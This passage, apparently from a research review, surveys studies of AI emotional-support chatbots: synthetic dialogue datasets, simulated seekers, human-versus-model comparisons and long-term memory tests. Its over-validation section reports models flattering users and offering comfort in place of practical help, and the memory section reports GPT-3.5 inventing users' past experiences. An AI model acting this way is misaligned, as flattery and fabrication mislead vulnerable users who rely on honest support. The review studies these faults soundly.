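Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argued in *SocialSim* that generated conversations were shallow because the model knew little about the seeker and copied examples without considering what the person was thinking. They took posts from PsyQA, a Chinese dataset in which people describe their psychological troubles, and removed those about suicide, racial discrimination and medical treatment. GPT-4 translated the remaining 3,229 posts and turned each into a persona with an age, occupation, personality,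 remedies already tried and hopes for the conversation. A persona for the woman whose shifts were cut might record that she had asked her manager once and got no answer.

GPT-4 then wrote a complete conversation for each persona. Before every supporter reply, it wrote the seeker's situation, their likely thoughts, what they might do as a result, and a strategy. The conversations in the resulting corpus, SSConv, average 24 messages.

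Paid workers rated samples from several datasets on a scale of 0 to 3. For helpfulness, SSConv scored 2.79, ExTES 2.50 and ESConv 2.16. A version of SSConv in which GPT-4 chose a strategy but skipped the other reasoning scored 2.60, so most of SSConv's lead over ESConv did not depend on that reasoning. The reasoning mattered more for how well the supporter seemed to understand the seeker, where the full version scored 2.86, the strategy-only version 2.51 and ESConv 2.49.

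Chen and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset and had workers chat with the resulting models. The workers preferred the SSConv model to the ESConv model in 65 of 72 comparisons and preferred the ESConv model in 2. They preferred the SSConv model to the model trained on ExTES in 37 comparisons and the ExTES model in 16, with 19 ties. On held-out ESConv conversations, the SSConv and ESConv models did not differ significantly on automatic scores, which mostly measure word overlap.

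People clearly like talking to a model trained on GPT-4's writing. Part of the reason is fluency, which the workers scored at 2.85 for the SSConv model and 1.93 for the ESConv model. The preference does not show that SSConv is a better record of how support works, because GPT-4 writes both the supporter's reply and the seeker's relief, so the reply never has to help a real person.

### Testing a supporter on a simulated seeker

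*ESC-Eval* (2024), a test framework, simulates only the seeker. A role-playing agent talks with the system under test, and human annotators then judge the conversation. The researchers reorganised material from seven datasets into 2,801 role cards, each defining a person for the agent to play. They also trained a model, ESC-Role, to play the roles, and report that it behaves more like a confused person than GPT-4 does.

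*ESC-Judge* (2025) also replaces the human judge with a language model. It builds a seeker from sampled stressors, life events and personality traits, has two supporters talk to that seeker separately, and has the language model judge the two transcripts. Using the same seeker role for both supporters is fairer than comparing conversations with different people. But a model playing the same role twice will not answer the same way each time, so some of the difference between the transcripts is due to chance.

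A simulated seeker can also be too easy to please, like the one in ESCA's sample dialogue who felt better after a single sympathetic sentence. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked eight counsellors with doctoral-level training in psychology to play the kind of client they found difficult. Each counsellor chatted with three Chinese support systems without knowing which was which, rated them and gave an interview.

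The counsellors' difficult clients gave very short answers, rejected help, hid the main problem, became more upset or saw everything in absolute terms, and some hinted at serious risk. The counsellors complained that the systems often gave a little sympathy and then advice, missed indirect signs of danger, and sometimes agreed with the seeker so strongly that they could reinforce a one-sided view.

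Yang and colleagues turned most of these behaviours into settings for a simulated seeker played by DeepSeek-V3.2. They left out signs of serious risk because the model's safety controls interfered. They tested 17 systems on 50 cases, once with an ordinary simulated seeker and once with the difficult one. Another language model, Qwen3-Max, scored the conversations from 1 to 5. The table gives the score with the ordinary seeker first, then the score with the difficult one.

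| System | Empathy | Engagement | Mood improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.00 → 3.12 | 4.94 → 1.82 | 4.88 → 1.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.00 → 2.76 | 5.00 → 1.70 | 4.98 → 1.38 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 4.80 → 2.32 | 4.40 → 1.42 | 4.04 → 1.14 |
| SoulChat2.0 (specialised) | 4.44 → 2.04 | 3.66 → 1.12 | 3.24 → 1.02 |
| EmoLLM (specialised) | 3.74 → 1.94 | 2.96 → 1.12 | 2.70 → 1.00 |

With the ordinary seeker, the best models scored close to 5 on almost everything, so the test barely distinguished them. With the difficult seeker, the large general models generally did better than the specialised ones. In one case, a man was caught between his mother and his wife, who were quarrelling over childcare. GPT-5.4 began with sympathy and a question. When he asked whether the question was useful, it admitted that it wasn't and gave him sentences to say to each of them, though he still ended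 up doubting that anything would work on his mother. EmoLLM advised patience, deep breathing and five quiet minutes a day, which he replied he didn't have.

The sharp fall in mood scores is partly a result of the simulation's design. At each turn, the simulator had a 30% chance of being required to worsen the seeker's emotion, whatever the supporter had written, and to blame the supporter's last reply. This setting caused most of the fall. On its own, it lowered SoulChat2.0's mood score from 3.24 to 1.10, while having the seeker disclose little lowered the score to 2.92.

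The counsellors also rated the systems much less severely than the model judge did. When they played difficult clients, they gave Doubao an average of 3.67 for mood improvement and EmoLLM 3.33. Across the eight systems in the expert study, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' was 0.71 for human-likeness, but only 0.23 for helpfulness and 0.09 for mood improvement. These correlations are imprecise because there were only eight systems, and the judge's mood scores were so uniformly low that they differed little between systems. Still, the judge agreed least with the experts on helpfulness and mood improvement, the measures closest to the purpose of emotional support.

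The difficult seekers were more clearly useful as training material. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 difficult conversations and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them. In the difficult test, the model's score for adapting its strategy rose from 1.28 to 2.14 after training on ordinary conversations, 2.50 on difficult ones and 2.62 on a mixture. Its mood score rose only from 1.10 to 1.42 with the mixture. The study covers only Chinese systems and seekers.

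### How distress changes in real and generated conversations

A high rating or a happy ending doesn't show that a generated conversation develops as a human one does. In November 2026, Gong and colleagues tested whether generated conversations do so by comparing ESConv with nine other datasets. Two of these are partly human. AnnoMI contains performed demonstrations of motivational interviewing, a counselling style for changing habits, and PsyDial combines real counsellors' turns with new seeker turns written by GPT-4o. Language models wrote the other seven entirely. Four of the seven already existed, and Gong and colleagues generated the other three, which contain 2,050 conversations in all. They split one of their own sets in two for analysis, so their results list eight synthetic sets.

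GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, gave every seeker message one of 38 emotion labels, each with a distress score between 0 and 1. On 705 messages from ESConv, its labels agreed fairly well with those of two other models (kappa 0.64 and 0.68), but this agreement doesn't show that the seekers felt those emotions. Gong and colleagues report no such check for their strategy labels, although the proportions of these labels in ESConv differ from those the supporters recorded. Reflection of Feelings, for example, accounts for 3.4% of the paper's labels and 7.8% of the supporters'.

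In ESConv, 95.2% of conversations begin with a negative emotion and 67.3% end with a positive one. Relief typically first appears a little past the halfway point, and the seeker's mood goes up and down. Some synthetic datasets end with a positive emotion more often, including SimPsyDial (84.2%) and PsyChain (88.2%). In others, most seekers never recover. In 93% of Gong and colleagues' early conversations between two model agents, the seeker stayed highly distressed throughout.

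Much of this variation comes from the instructions used to generate the conversations. SimPsyDial's supporter must ask the seeker, late in the conversation, to summarise what has improved. PsychEval's prompts require some resistance and a change of topic in each session, and its seekers' moods change the most. ESConv's positive endings partly result from how Liu and colleagues filtered the chats.

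The supporters also use strategies differently. In ESConv, no strategy accounts for more than 24% of supporter turns, while two strategies dominate in each synthetic set. Self-disclosure makes up 11.9% of turns in ESConv and between 0 and 2.5% in the synthetic sets. The gap comes partly from how the datasets were designed. Every dataset except ESConv follows the norms of professional counselling, and Gong and colleagues instructed their two-agent supporter not to tell any personal stories. Test designers now set similar rules. The version of ESC-Eval in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) allows self-disclosure only if it fits an identity the supporter has been given, and bans invented experiences.

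### Whether the seeker responds to the supporter

Gong and colleagues' most important measure is conditional mutual information, which they use to estimate how much the supporter's move tells us about the seeker's next state, once we already know the seeker's current state. They sorted distress into low, medium and high. If Y is the seeker's current state, S the supporter's strategy and Y′ the seeker's next state, the measure is

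I(S; Y′ | Y) = Σ p(y, s, y′) × log₂ [ p(y′ | y, s) / p(y′ | y) ]

The fraction compares how likely a next state is when we know the strategy with how likely it is when we don't. If strategy makes no difference, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the total are both 0. The total is measured in bits. Learning which of three equally likely states comes next would provide 1.58 bits of information.

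Suppose supporters answer very distressed seekers with a question half the time and with reassurance the other half. If 30% of seekers calm down after a question and 50% after reassurance, knowing the strategy gives about 0.030 bits of information about whether a seeker calms down. If the rates are 35% and 45%, it gives about 0.0075 bits.

A raw estimate of how much information strategy gives about relief would be too high for two reasons. With limited data, chance patterns always add a little information. Supporters also tend to ask questions early and reassure later, while seekers tend to calm down later, so strategy would seem to predict relief even if neither person was responding to the other.

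To correct for this, Gong and colleagues shuffled the supporters' strategies among turns with the same seeker state and in the same fifth of the conversation. They subtracted the information that remained after shuffling and called the result stage-adjusted coupling. They calculated it separately for the supporter's strategy and for the emotional tone of the supporter's message.

| Dataset | Who wrote it | Strategy coupling (bits) | Emotion coupling (bits) |
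|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Crowdworkers | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| PsyDial | Real counsellors, model-written seekers | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| AnnoMI | Human performers | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| CACTUS | One model, following a counselling plan | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| PsychEval | One model, following a treatment plan | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| SimPsyDial | Two model agents | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| PsyChain | A chain of model agents | 0.004 | 0.007 |
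| Gong's four sets | One model or two agents | 0.003 to 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.007 |

All eight synthetic sets have significantly weaker emotion coupling than ESConv, and all but CACTUS and PsychEval have significantly weaker strategy coupling. Gong and colleagues attribute these two sets' high scores to joint authorship, since a single model working from a plan can write the reassurance to fit the seeker's planned relief. This is plausible, but their own single-model sets score much lower, so joint authorship without a detailed plan is not enough.

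PsyDial's figures suggest that real counsellors' turns preserve some of the connection between the two speakers. That evidence is also compromised, because GPT-4o could see the counsellor's later turns while writing the seeker's.

### Better instructions and newer models

Extra instructions alone might make generated seekers respond more realistically. For each weakness, Gong and colleagues wrote such instructions and had GPT-4o produce 100 conversations with the old prompt and 100 with the new.

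| Measure | Old prompt | New prompt | ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a positive ending | 53% | 58% | 67.3% |
| Point at which relief first appears (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Strategy coupling (bits) | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| Emotion coupling (bits) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| Average change in distress per supporter turn | −0.009 | −0.009 | −0.041 |

The instructions made the overall shape of the conversations more like ESConv, but strategy coupling stayed at a third of the human level and the average relief per turn did not change.

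GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better on these interactional measures. With the new instructions, strategy coupling went from 0.010 to 0.009 for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 0.009 to 0.012 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 0.011 to 0.008 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger general ability has not solved the problem, at least when one model writes the whole conversation in a single pass.

The experiment did not target strategy coupling directly, because the coupling instruction told the seeker to react to the warmth of the supporter's last message and did not mention strategies. Gong and colleagues also kept the original schedule in the prompt, which tells the model at which message to begin closing the conversation. They did not try the new instructions on two separate agents, where the seeker cannot know what the supporter will write next.

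### How much of the change in distress strategy explains

Even in ESConv, the supporter's strategy explains only 1.9% of the change in the seeker's distress from one turn to the next. On average, distress is lower in the seeker's next message after 48.2% of suggestions, 45.5% of self-disclosures and 45.1% of affirmations, but after only 30.4% of questions. However, outcomes vary so much within each strategy that the label barely helps predict how a particular seeker will respond.

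This counts against a strong version of strategy control, in which choosing the right label largely determines how good the reply is. "You've never missed a payment" and "I'm sure it will be fine" are both affirmations, but only the first would show the woman with the reduced shifts that someone had been listening. The eight labels leave out most of what distinguishes a good reply from a poor one. A small effect also fits the earlier human tests, in which people modestly preferred a model already trained on ESConv when strategies were added.

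The choice of strategy can matter even when the strategy label explains little. The supporters in ESConv had passed an examination and usually chose a sensible strategy, so the data contain few very bad choices to compare with good ones. If every supporter always chose well, the label would explain almost nothing, but a badly timed suggestion could still do harm. Kang and colleagues' planner, for example, mainly prevented bad replies.

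The measure also captures effects only one turn ahead. A question about how many hours the woman has lost may bring no relief at the time but make good advice possible ten messages later. Small changes also add up, since an average fall in distress of 0.041 per supporter turn comes to about half the scale over a dozen turns.

Other problems could make the effect look larger than it is. Gratitude counts as a low-distress emotion, so a seeker who politely answers a suggestion with "thanks, I'll try that," as people often do, appears to have calmed down. Supporters also tend to give advice when the seeker is ready for it, and some of those seekers would have felt better anyway. Errors in the strategy and emotion labels, by contrast, make any real connection between the two look weaker. These are associations in recorded conversations, so they cannot show what would have happened if the supporter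 had used a different strategy at the same moment.

This problem is harder for planners that learn from simulated seekers. In human conversations, a single supporter move has only a small detectable effect on the seeker's next reply, and in most generated conversations the effect is even smaller. A planner may instead learn to rely on patterns in the simulated seeker's behavior, such as calming down at a predictable point.

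## Generic empathy, strategy use and human replies compared

The case for strategy control began with the claim that warm replies are not enough without a plan. In 2021 a chatbot trained on ESConv beat an untuned one by more than three to one, which made the claim plausible. General-purpose models now write far better replies, and researchers have compared them with human supporters, including some with training.

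These studies measure three different things, which people often confuse. The table applies each one to the woman whose manager cut her shifts.

| What researchers measure | What they would ask in her case | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| How a reply looks to a judge | Does a stranger who reads the reply find it compassionate? | The writer can produce text that people recognise as supportive |
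| How the recipient feels just afterwards | Does she feel heard, or less frightened, when the chat ends? | The exchange comforted her for the moment |
| Whether the person copes better | A month later, does she have her hours in writing, and is she sleeping? | The support helped her deal with the problem |

A reply can do well on one measure and badly on another. Telling a woman who is unhappy at work "You deserve so much better than this job" may impress a reader and comfort her for an evening, but leave her worse off if she resigns the next morning without another job.

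### Current models against human supporters

*HEART* compares people and language models at the same points in ESConv conversations. It uses 280 points where a seeker showed distress or asked for help, plus 20 conversations in which a language model rewrote the seeker's side to make it angry or resistant. For each of these 300 cases, 16 models and three people from a pool of 12 crowdworkers and clinicians each wrote the supporter's next message, limited to one to three sentences. The models were told to act as a supportive listener and acknowledge feelings, and none planned a strategy, so their replies were generic empathy as defined earlier.

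Human judges then compared pairs of replies without knowing who had written them. Between a model and a person, they chose the model's reply 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and called the rest ties. Language models judged the pairs too, using a scoring guide with five dimensions:

- human alignment, or sounding like a thoughtful person;
- empathic responsiveness, or acknowledging the seeker's feelings without judging them;
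- attunement, or picking up the particular details of the conversation;
- resonance, or moving the conversation forward with a useful question or next step;
- task-following, or staying within a supporter's role and addressing what the seeker wants.

The table gives percentile scores on these dimensions and an overall Elo rating. A writer rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of comparisons between them.

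| Writer | Human alignment | Empathic responsiveness | Attunement | Resonance | Task-following | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.9 | 68.9 | 91.3 | 74.7 | 89.5 | 1612 |
| Polaris 4.0 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 77.2 | 85.9 | 71.3 | 1604 |
| Best human reply | 52.6 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 51.9 | 55.5 | 1510 |
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 41.1 | 50.7 | 46.0 | 63.9 | 1496 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 21.2 | 18.1 | 11.8 | 14.9 | 15.5 | 1385 |
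| Original ESConv supporter | 9.5 | 10.3 | 22.5 | 15.1 | 17.1 | 1343 |

The human row is a demanding comparison because it uses the best of the three human replies to each conversation. Eight of the 16 models still rank above it.

GPT-5's lead over the best human replies was largest on attunement and smallest on sounding human. Llama 3.1, an older model, did very badly on attunement. The usual complaint about generic empathy, that its replies would suit almost any bad news, therefore seems to apply much less to stronger models, at least when they write a single message.

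However, the dimension scores came from language models, which are imperfect judges. They agreed with human judges on 78.7% of comparisons, close to the 79.5% agreement between humans, but on only 61.3% of those where the humans were divided. When the models disagreed with people, they more often favoured warm replies that ignored the details of the conversation.

The original ESConv supporters ranked last, below every model. They typed their messages during a live chat and averaged about 20 words, while HEART's writers had time to think and could use about 40, so the gap probably exaggerates how poor the original messages were. The result is still a problem for strategy-controlled systems, because most of them were trained on those messages.

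The exact ranking warrants caution because second-placed Polaris 4.0 belongs to Hippocratic AI, whose staff helped write the paper, and because the paper gives inconsistent numbers of judges and models. The broad result, that people often prefer a good model's reply to a human one, is more secure because other researchers have found it too.

HEART did not include a strategy-controlled system, so it cannot show whether choosing a strategy first would improve on GPT-5. Affective Flow, which learned strategies from simulated conversations, clearly beat GPT-4o in an earlier comparison of single replies. But GPT-4o ranks slightly below the best human replies in HEART, and a stronger model would leave less room for improvement.

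### Balanced strategies and preferred replies

HEART also used a language model to label the strategies in each reply, choosing from a list of 15. The model's labels matched those agreed on by two human annotators fairly well on 300 sampled replies, with an average F1 score of 0.86.

Human writers spread their replies more evenly across the listed strategies than the models did. The gap between their most-used and least-used strategies was 60 percentage points, compared with 71 for the Llama models, 76 for Google's Gemini models, and 80 for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. The models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, which resembles the preference bias that Kang and colleagues measured.

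In this test of single replies, the imbalance did not make judges dislike what the models wrote. The GPT and Claude families had the least even spread of strategies, but they included six of the eight models that ranked above the best human replies. The Llama family had the most even spread and took three of the four lowest places among the models.

The comparison also favours people on variety because it pools replies from 12 writers with different habits but treats each model separately. Its list of strategies includes chit-chat, stress management and two kinds of reframing but omits self-disclosure, so a supporter who said they had lost shifts too would get no credit for the strategy most typical of a peer.

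Humans did relatively better in the 20 resistant conversations, where the strongest models only matched the average human. Humans more often named the tension or set a boundary, while the models kept offering reassurance and solutions. This suggests that a warm manner has limits when the seeker pushes back, but the evidence is weak because there were so few conversations and a language model had rewritten all of them.

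### What models give over several turns

A single reply cannot show what a model leaves out over a whole conversation. Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) examined this in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, using 472 posts by people seeking support in five Reddit communities, including ones for mothers, fathers and non-binary people. A language model cut each post into consecutive fragments without changing the words. The researchers sent the fragments to a chatbot one at a time, so it learned about the problem gradually, as it would in a real chat.

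This method avoids the problem of simulated seekers who feel better after one kind sentence. But the next fragment arrives regardless of what the chatbot says, so the user can't react to its replies or complain if it misses a question.

Star and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 billion. Another language model labelled each reply with up to three categories from the Social Support Behavior Code. Llama gave advice in 58.9% of its turns and encouragement in 34.3%. The table shows how often the two models used five other kinds of support.

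| Kind of support | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, or agreeing with the user's view or conduct | 55.7% | about 60% to 67% |
| Situational appraisal, or offering another way to see the situation | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Teaching, or explaining facts and skills | 10.9% | 4.3% |
| Sympathy, or expressing sorrow | 3.1% | 39.9% |
| Presence, or offering to be there | 2.2% | 25.6% |

Both models validated often and taught rarely, but they otherwise differed so much that a single description of "AI support" would be misleading. OLMo offered to be there for the user in a quarter of its turns, while Llama almost never did. Friends can offer loans, prayer and access, which means introducing someone to new people, but the researchers left out these categories because they were too rare to analyse.

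Star and colleagues also tested whether a model changes its support when it treats the user as more distressed. They trained simple classifiers to estimate the user's distress from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Between the lowest and highest estimates, teaching fell from 35.8% to 8.3% of Llama's turns, and validation rose from 28.4% to 59.4%. Teaching also fell in OLMo, but its validation rate was high at all levels of estimated distress.

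Teaching less can be good support, because a very upset person may not want an explanation yet. ESC's stages put comfort before action for the same reason. But the estimates of distress were often too high. Only 17.6% of turns from posts that people had rated as showing no distress received the lowest estimate, so the model may have offered comfort to some users who mostly wanted information.

The chatbots had instructions to be warm, validate the user's feelings, offer gentle encouragement and keep their replies short. This probably explains part of the pattern, because a short reply that has to validate and encourage has little room for teaching. Star and colleagues did not test other instructions, and their results may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

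### Outside raters and trained supporters

The strongest evidence for AI replies comes from comparisons with people selected or trained for empathy. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 participants. The researchers wrote ten short descriptions of personal experiences, half good and half bad, and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from five online participants whom the researchers had picked from ten for their compassionate writing. In the other two, they came from five volunteers trained to answer a Toronto crisis line.

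Participants read a human reply and an AI reply to each description and rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher the AI replies scored.

| Experiment | Human writers | AI's lead, authors hidden | AI's lead, authors shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected online participants | 0.58 | not tested |
| 2 | Selected online participants | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |
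| 4 | Crisis-line volunteers | not tested | 0.50 |

Telling readers who had written each reply cut the AI's lead by more than half in the second and third experiments but did not eliminate it. In the third experiment, participants chose the AI's reply as better 62% of the time when they knew who had written each reply and 74% of the time when they did not. The AI's advantage was larger for bad experiences, the ones that matter for emotional support, than for good ones.

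The comparison puts the volunteers at a disadvantage because they are skilled at answering telephone calls. On a call they can hear the caller's voice, ask questions and change course, but here they wrote one reply to an invented person. In a separate comparison, readers rated the volunteers' replies no higher than those of the selected online participants, so the training may not help much with this kind of writing. The results show that a model's messages look more compassionate than those of trained humans under these conditions, but not that a distressed caller would be better off with the model.

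Labelling a text as written by a person or an AI sometimes hardly matters to readers. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) tested this with advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. They used 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4, all chosen because earlier readers had found them especially human. They told participants that the texts came from a person or from an AI, whether or not this was true. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, GPT-4's advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for overall quality and the human advice 3.58, and the label made no significant difference.

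Nearly a third of the participants in that experiment could not recall what they had been told about authorship, so Festor and colleagues repeated it with 500 people and a label on every page. GPT-4's advice again scored higher, at 4.05 to 3.46. This time the AI label lowered the rating for quality from 3.91 to 3.60, and the rating for whether the author seemed to share the friend's emotions from 3.41 to 3.08. Readers seem more willing to believe that an AI understands a feeling than that it has one.

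### When recipients know that an AI wrote the reply

A reader judging advice to an imaginary friend has nothing at stake. The label matters more consistently in studies where people describe their own troubles and rate the replies they receive.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the reply more empathic and supportive than participants who were told it came from an AI, and they reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. Since an AI wrote both groups' replies, the difference came from what people believed about the author. It came mainly from replies that stressed caring and shared feeling. Participants who were told that a person had written the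 reply but suspected that AI had helped rated it lower.

Whether a recipient would do better with an accurately labeled AI reply or an accurately labeled human one depends on how much the AI label reduces the reply's benefit. Ovsyannikova and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but the two were about equal once the replies were accurately labeled.

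In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether a human or an AI would reply to them and were always told truthfully which one did. Across four studies, they chose a human 57% to 62% of the time. When they chose the AI, they rated its replies as more empathic and felt more heard. On a seven-point scale, ratings of feeling heard were 0.84 points higher for the AI than for undergraduate writers, but only 0.21 points higher than for the selected and trained writers from Ovsyannikova's experiments.

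The fourth study is the most informative because the first three used imagined situations. In the fourth, 148 people described six of their own experiences and chose whether an AI or a person would reply to each. Several hours later, those who returned read a real reply to one or two of them. The AI's replies scored 0.26 points higher than the human replies on both empathy and feeling heard. But each participant compared a reply to a problem they had taken to an AI with a reply to a different problem they had taken to a person. People might take different kinds of problems to each, or go to an AI when they already expect it to help.

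Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, separated people's choice of partner from the help they received. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other, told them which it was, and had the pair chat live for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the final comparison covers 944 people who shared an experience.

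Participants who wanted an AI and got one rated the conversation well above those who talked to a human stranger. They scored it 0.72 points higher for empathy and 1.22 higher for satisfaction than people who also wanted an AI but got a human. Participants who wanted a human but got an AI were somewhat more satisfied than either group that talked to a human, but their scores for empathy, enjoyment and wish to continue were no higher.

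A language-model judge found no difference in empathy between the AI's messages to people who had wanted it and to people who hadn't. If that judgement is right, the two groups experienced equally empathic messages differently. A judge who only reads the transcript would miss that difference, which is a good reason not to substitute outsiders' ratings for the recipient's own view.

In Shi and colleagues' study, participants who had wanted a human to talk to and were given one reported less emotional support than they had predicted. Among those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The researchers asked immediately after the chat, so the answers may partly reflect a fresh impression.

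These studies support the fairly strong claim that, in the short term, a person who knows they are talking to an AI can feel at least as well supported as they would by a stranger, and better supported if they wanted to talk to an AI. The claim is limited to strangers because nobody in these experiments talked to a friend, a sibling or someone who had lived through the same trouble, who are the people ESC's founders hoped to imitate.

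### Over-validation

Acknowledging a feeling is easy to confuse with endorsing a judgement. If the woman with the reduced shifts says she is frightened, replying "That makes sense when you can't plan your rent" acknowledges the feeling. If she says her manager is trying to force her out, replying "You're right, he clearly wants you gone" endorses an explanation that nobody has checked. Over-validation is support that agrees too readily or keeps offering comfort when the person needs practical help. Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for the wider tendency to please users by agreeing with or praising them.

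A warm style makes the error hard to notice. The 2021 chatbot that called cutting off contact with a drinking friend "a great idea" sounded supportive, and so would a modern model that said the same thing more gracefully. The counsellors in Yang and colleagues' study found the same fault in current systems. Users argue about the problem too. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions of AI companions and found a recurring tension between validation and delusion.

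Star and colleagues describe a case in which a chatbot seems to offer comfort in place of practical help. A 16-year-old boy writes that his girlfriend is pregnant and that he has no idea what to do, what to buy or where to find parenting courses. In its early turns, the chatbot asks how the couple will manage school and work. It later praises him as "very sweet and selfless", and it ends its answer to his practical questions by promising that he will be an amazing father. When given the whole post at once, the same model suggests parenting courses, financial planning and talking to a trusted adult.

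The case is not clear-cut, because the chatbot did include a list of advice in its last turn. Llama's overall rate of advice also stayed about the same as estimated distress rose, but its rate of teaching fell, so it explained much less to distressed users. OLMo did less of both, and its rate of advice fell by 11.8 percentage points.

Estimates of how often models over-validate are also rough. The audit's definition of validation includes explicit agreement with a person's views or conduct as well as acceptance of their feelings. In a sample of Llama's turns, the language model used for labelling marked 54.2% as validating, while two human annotators marked 40.7% and 14.8%. The labels don't record whether agreement with the user was justified.

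The usual tests could still reward the habit. When HEART's language-model judges disagreed with people, the judges tended to prefer warm, unspecific replies, so training a system to satisfy such judges would push it towards those replies. Ratings from recipients may not correct the error, because people who have just been told they are right have little reason to give the conversation a low rating. Telling recipients that the author is an AI may not protect them either, since readers in Festor and colleagues' study preferred GPT-4's advice even when they knew its source.

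To test whether over-validation harms people, researchers would have to give similar seekers replies that either agreed with them or questioned their account, then find out what they did. For the woman, that would mean asking a few weeks later whether she had spoken to her manager, still had her job and had paid the rent. Neither the audit nor HEART followed people over time, and the disclosure experiments measured feelings and preferences rather than how people managed their problems. The evidence shows that generic AI support often looks and feels good, but not yet that it helps people cope.

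## Support that continues over many conversations

Suppose the woman whose manager cut her shifts returns to the same chatbot three weeks later and types, "He still hasn't put anything in writing." If the system kept nothing from the first conversation, it will have to ask who she means. If it kept a record, it can carry on, but it has to notice what has changed, because she may have found a second job or fallen behind with the rent. If she doesn't return, it has to decide whether to write to her. If she returns every night for a year, somebody should ask whether she is coping better or has only found a reliable way to calm down before bed.

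The 2021 definition of ESC covers only a fall in distress by the end of a conversation, not support that continues over many. Researchers have since built chatbots that contact the user first and tests of long-term memory, but they have hardly begun to measure what happens to the person over time.

### Remembering what the user said

*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests memory on long conversation histories for 18 invented users. Each history started with several ESConv conversations from different seekers, which the researchers treated as one person's. GPT-4o then wrote a timeline of later events and new conversations to go with it, and human annotators corrected the results. The average history has 22 conversations over about 15 months.

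The researchers wrote 1,209 questions about these histories to test five abilities, and GPT-4o marked each answer from 0 to 2. The table gives invented examples for the woman with the reduced shifts, along with GPT-4o's own scores in two setups. In one, it received the history directly, up to its limit of 16,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads). In the other, it used retrieval, in which a search program picked out the four past conversations that seemed most relevant.

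| Ability | Example | History given directly | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting information | How many days a week did she lose? | 1.22 | 1.46 |
| Reasoning about time | Did she fall behind with the rent before or after she asked her manager? | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Detecting conflicts | She once said she had no savings and now mentions some. Which is true today? | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| Abstaining | What is her sister's name, if she never mentioned a sister? | 1.67 | 1.30 |
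| Modelling the user | How does she usually react to uncertainty? | 1.13 | 1.19 |

Retrieval helped most with facts and contradictions, and barely helped with time or the user's character. It made GPT-4o worse at declining to answer when it lacked the information. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra material made the model overconfident. This is a serious fault in a support conversation, because asking about a sister who doesn't exist would show the woman that nobody had been listening.

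Giving a model more text was not a reliable alternative. Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model, can in principle read 128,000 tokens, but it scored higher with 2,000 tokens of history (0.56) than with 20,000 (0.42).

The researchers also had models hold 34 new conversations in which GPT-4o played the returning user and then scored the supporter from 1 to 5. Each cell below gives the score without history, then the score with it.

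| Supporter | Memory | Personalisation | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 → 5.00 | 3.32 → 5.00 | 2.79 → 5.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.95 → 4.68 | 3.79 → 4.74 | 3.32 → 4.68 |
| Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) | 1.42 → 4.37 | 2.84 → 4.42 | 2.53 → 4.32 |
| Ministral (8 billion) | 2.42 → 4.53 | 2.79 → 4.58 | 3.26 → 4.58 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 2.90 → 3.68 | 3.53 → 4.05 | 3.21 → 3.90 |

GPT-3.5 scored nearly 3 for memory when it had nothing to remember, because it made up plausible past experiences for the user and the judge gave it credit for them.

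In four of the five models Chen and colleagues tested, adding the history raised the score for emotional support more than the score for personalisation. These results do not support their conclusion that emotional support depends less on memory than personalisation does, which they base on the idea that a supporter can use general strategies instead.

The perfect scores for GPT-4o are also suspect, because the same model had written most of the histories, played the user and marked the result. A stricter measure was the share of recorded facts about the user that appeared in the supporter's replies. For GPT-4o, this was 0.23 without history, 0.35 with it and 0.38 with retrieval. A good supporter need not mention everything they know, but a score of 5 for memory doesn't mean that the model used most of what it had.

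### Choosing which memory to bring up

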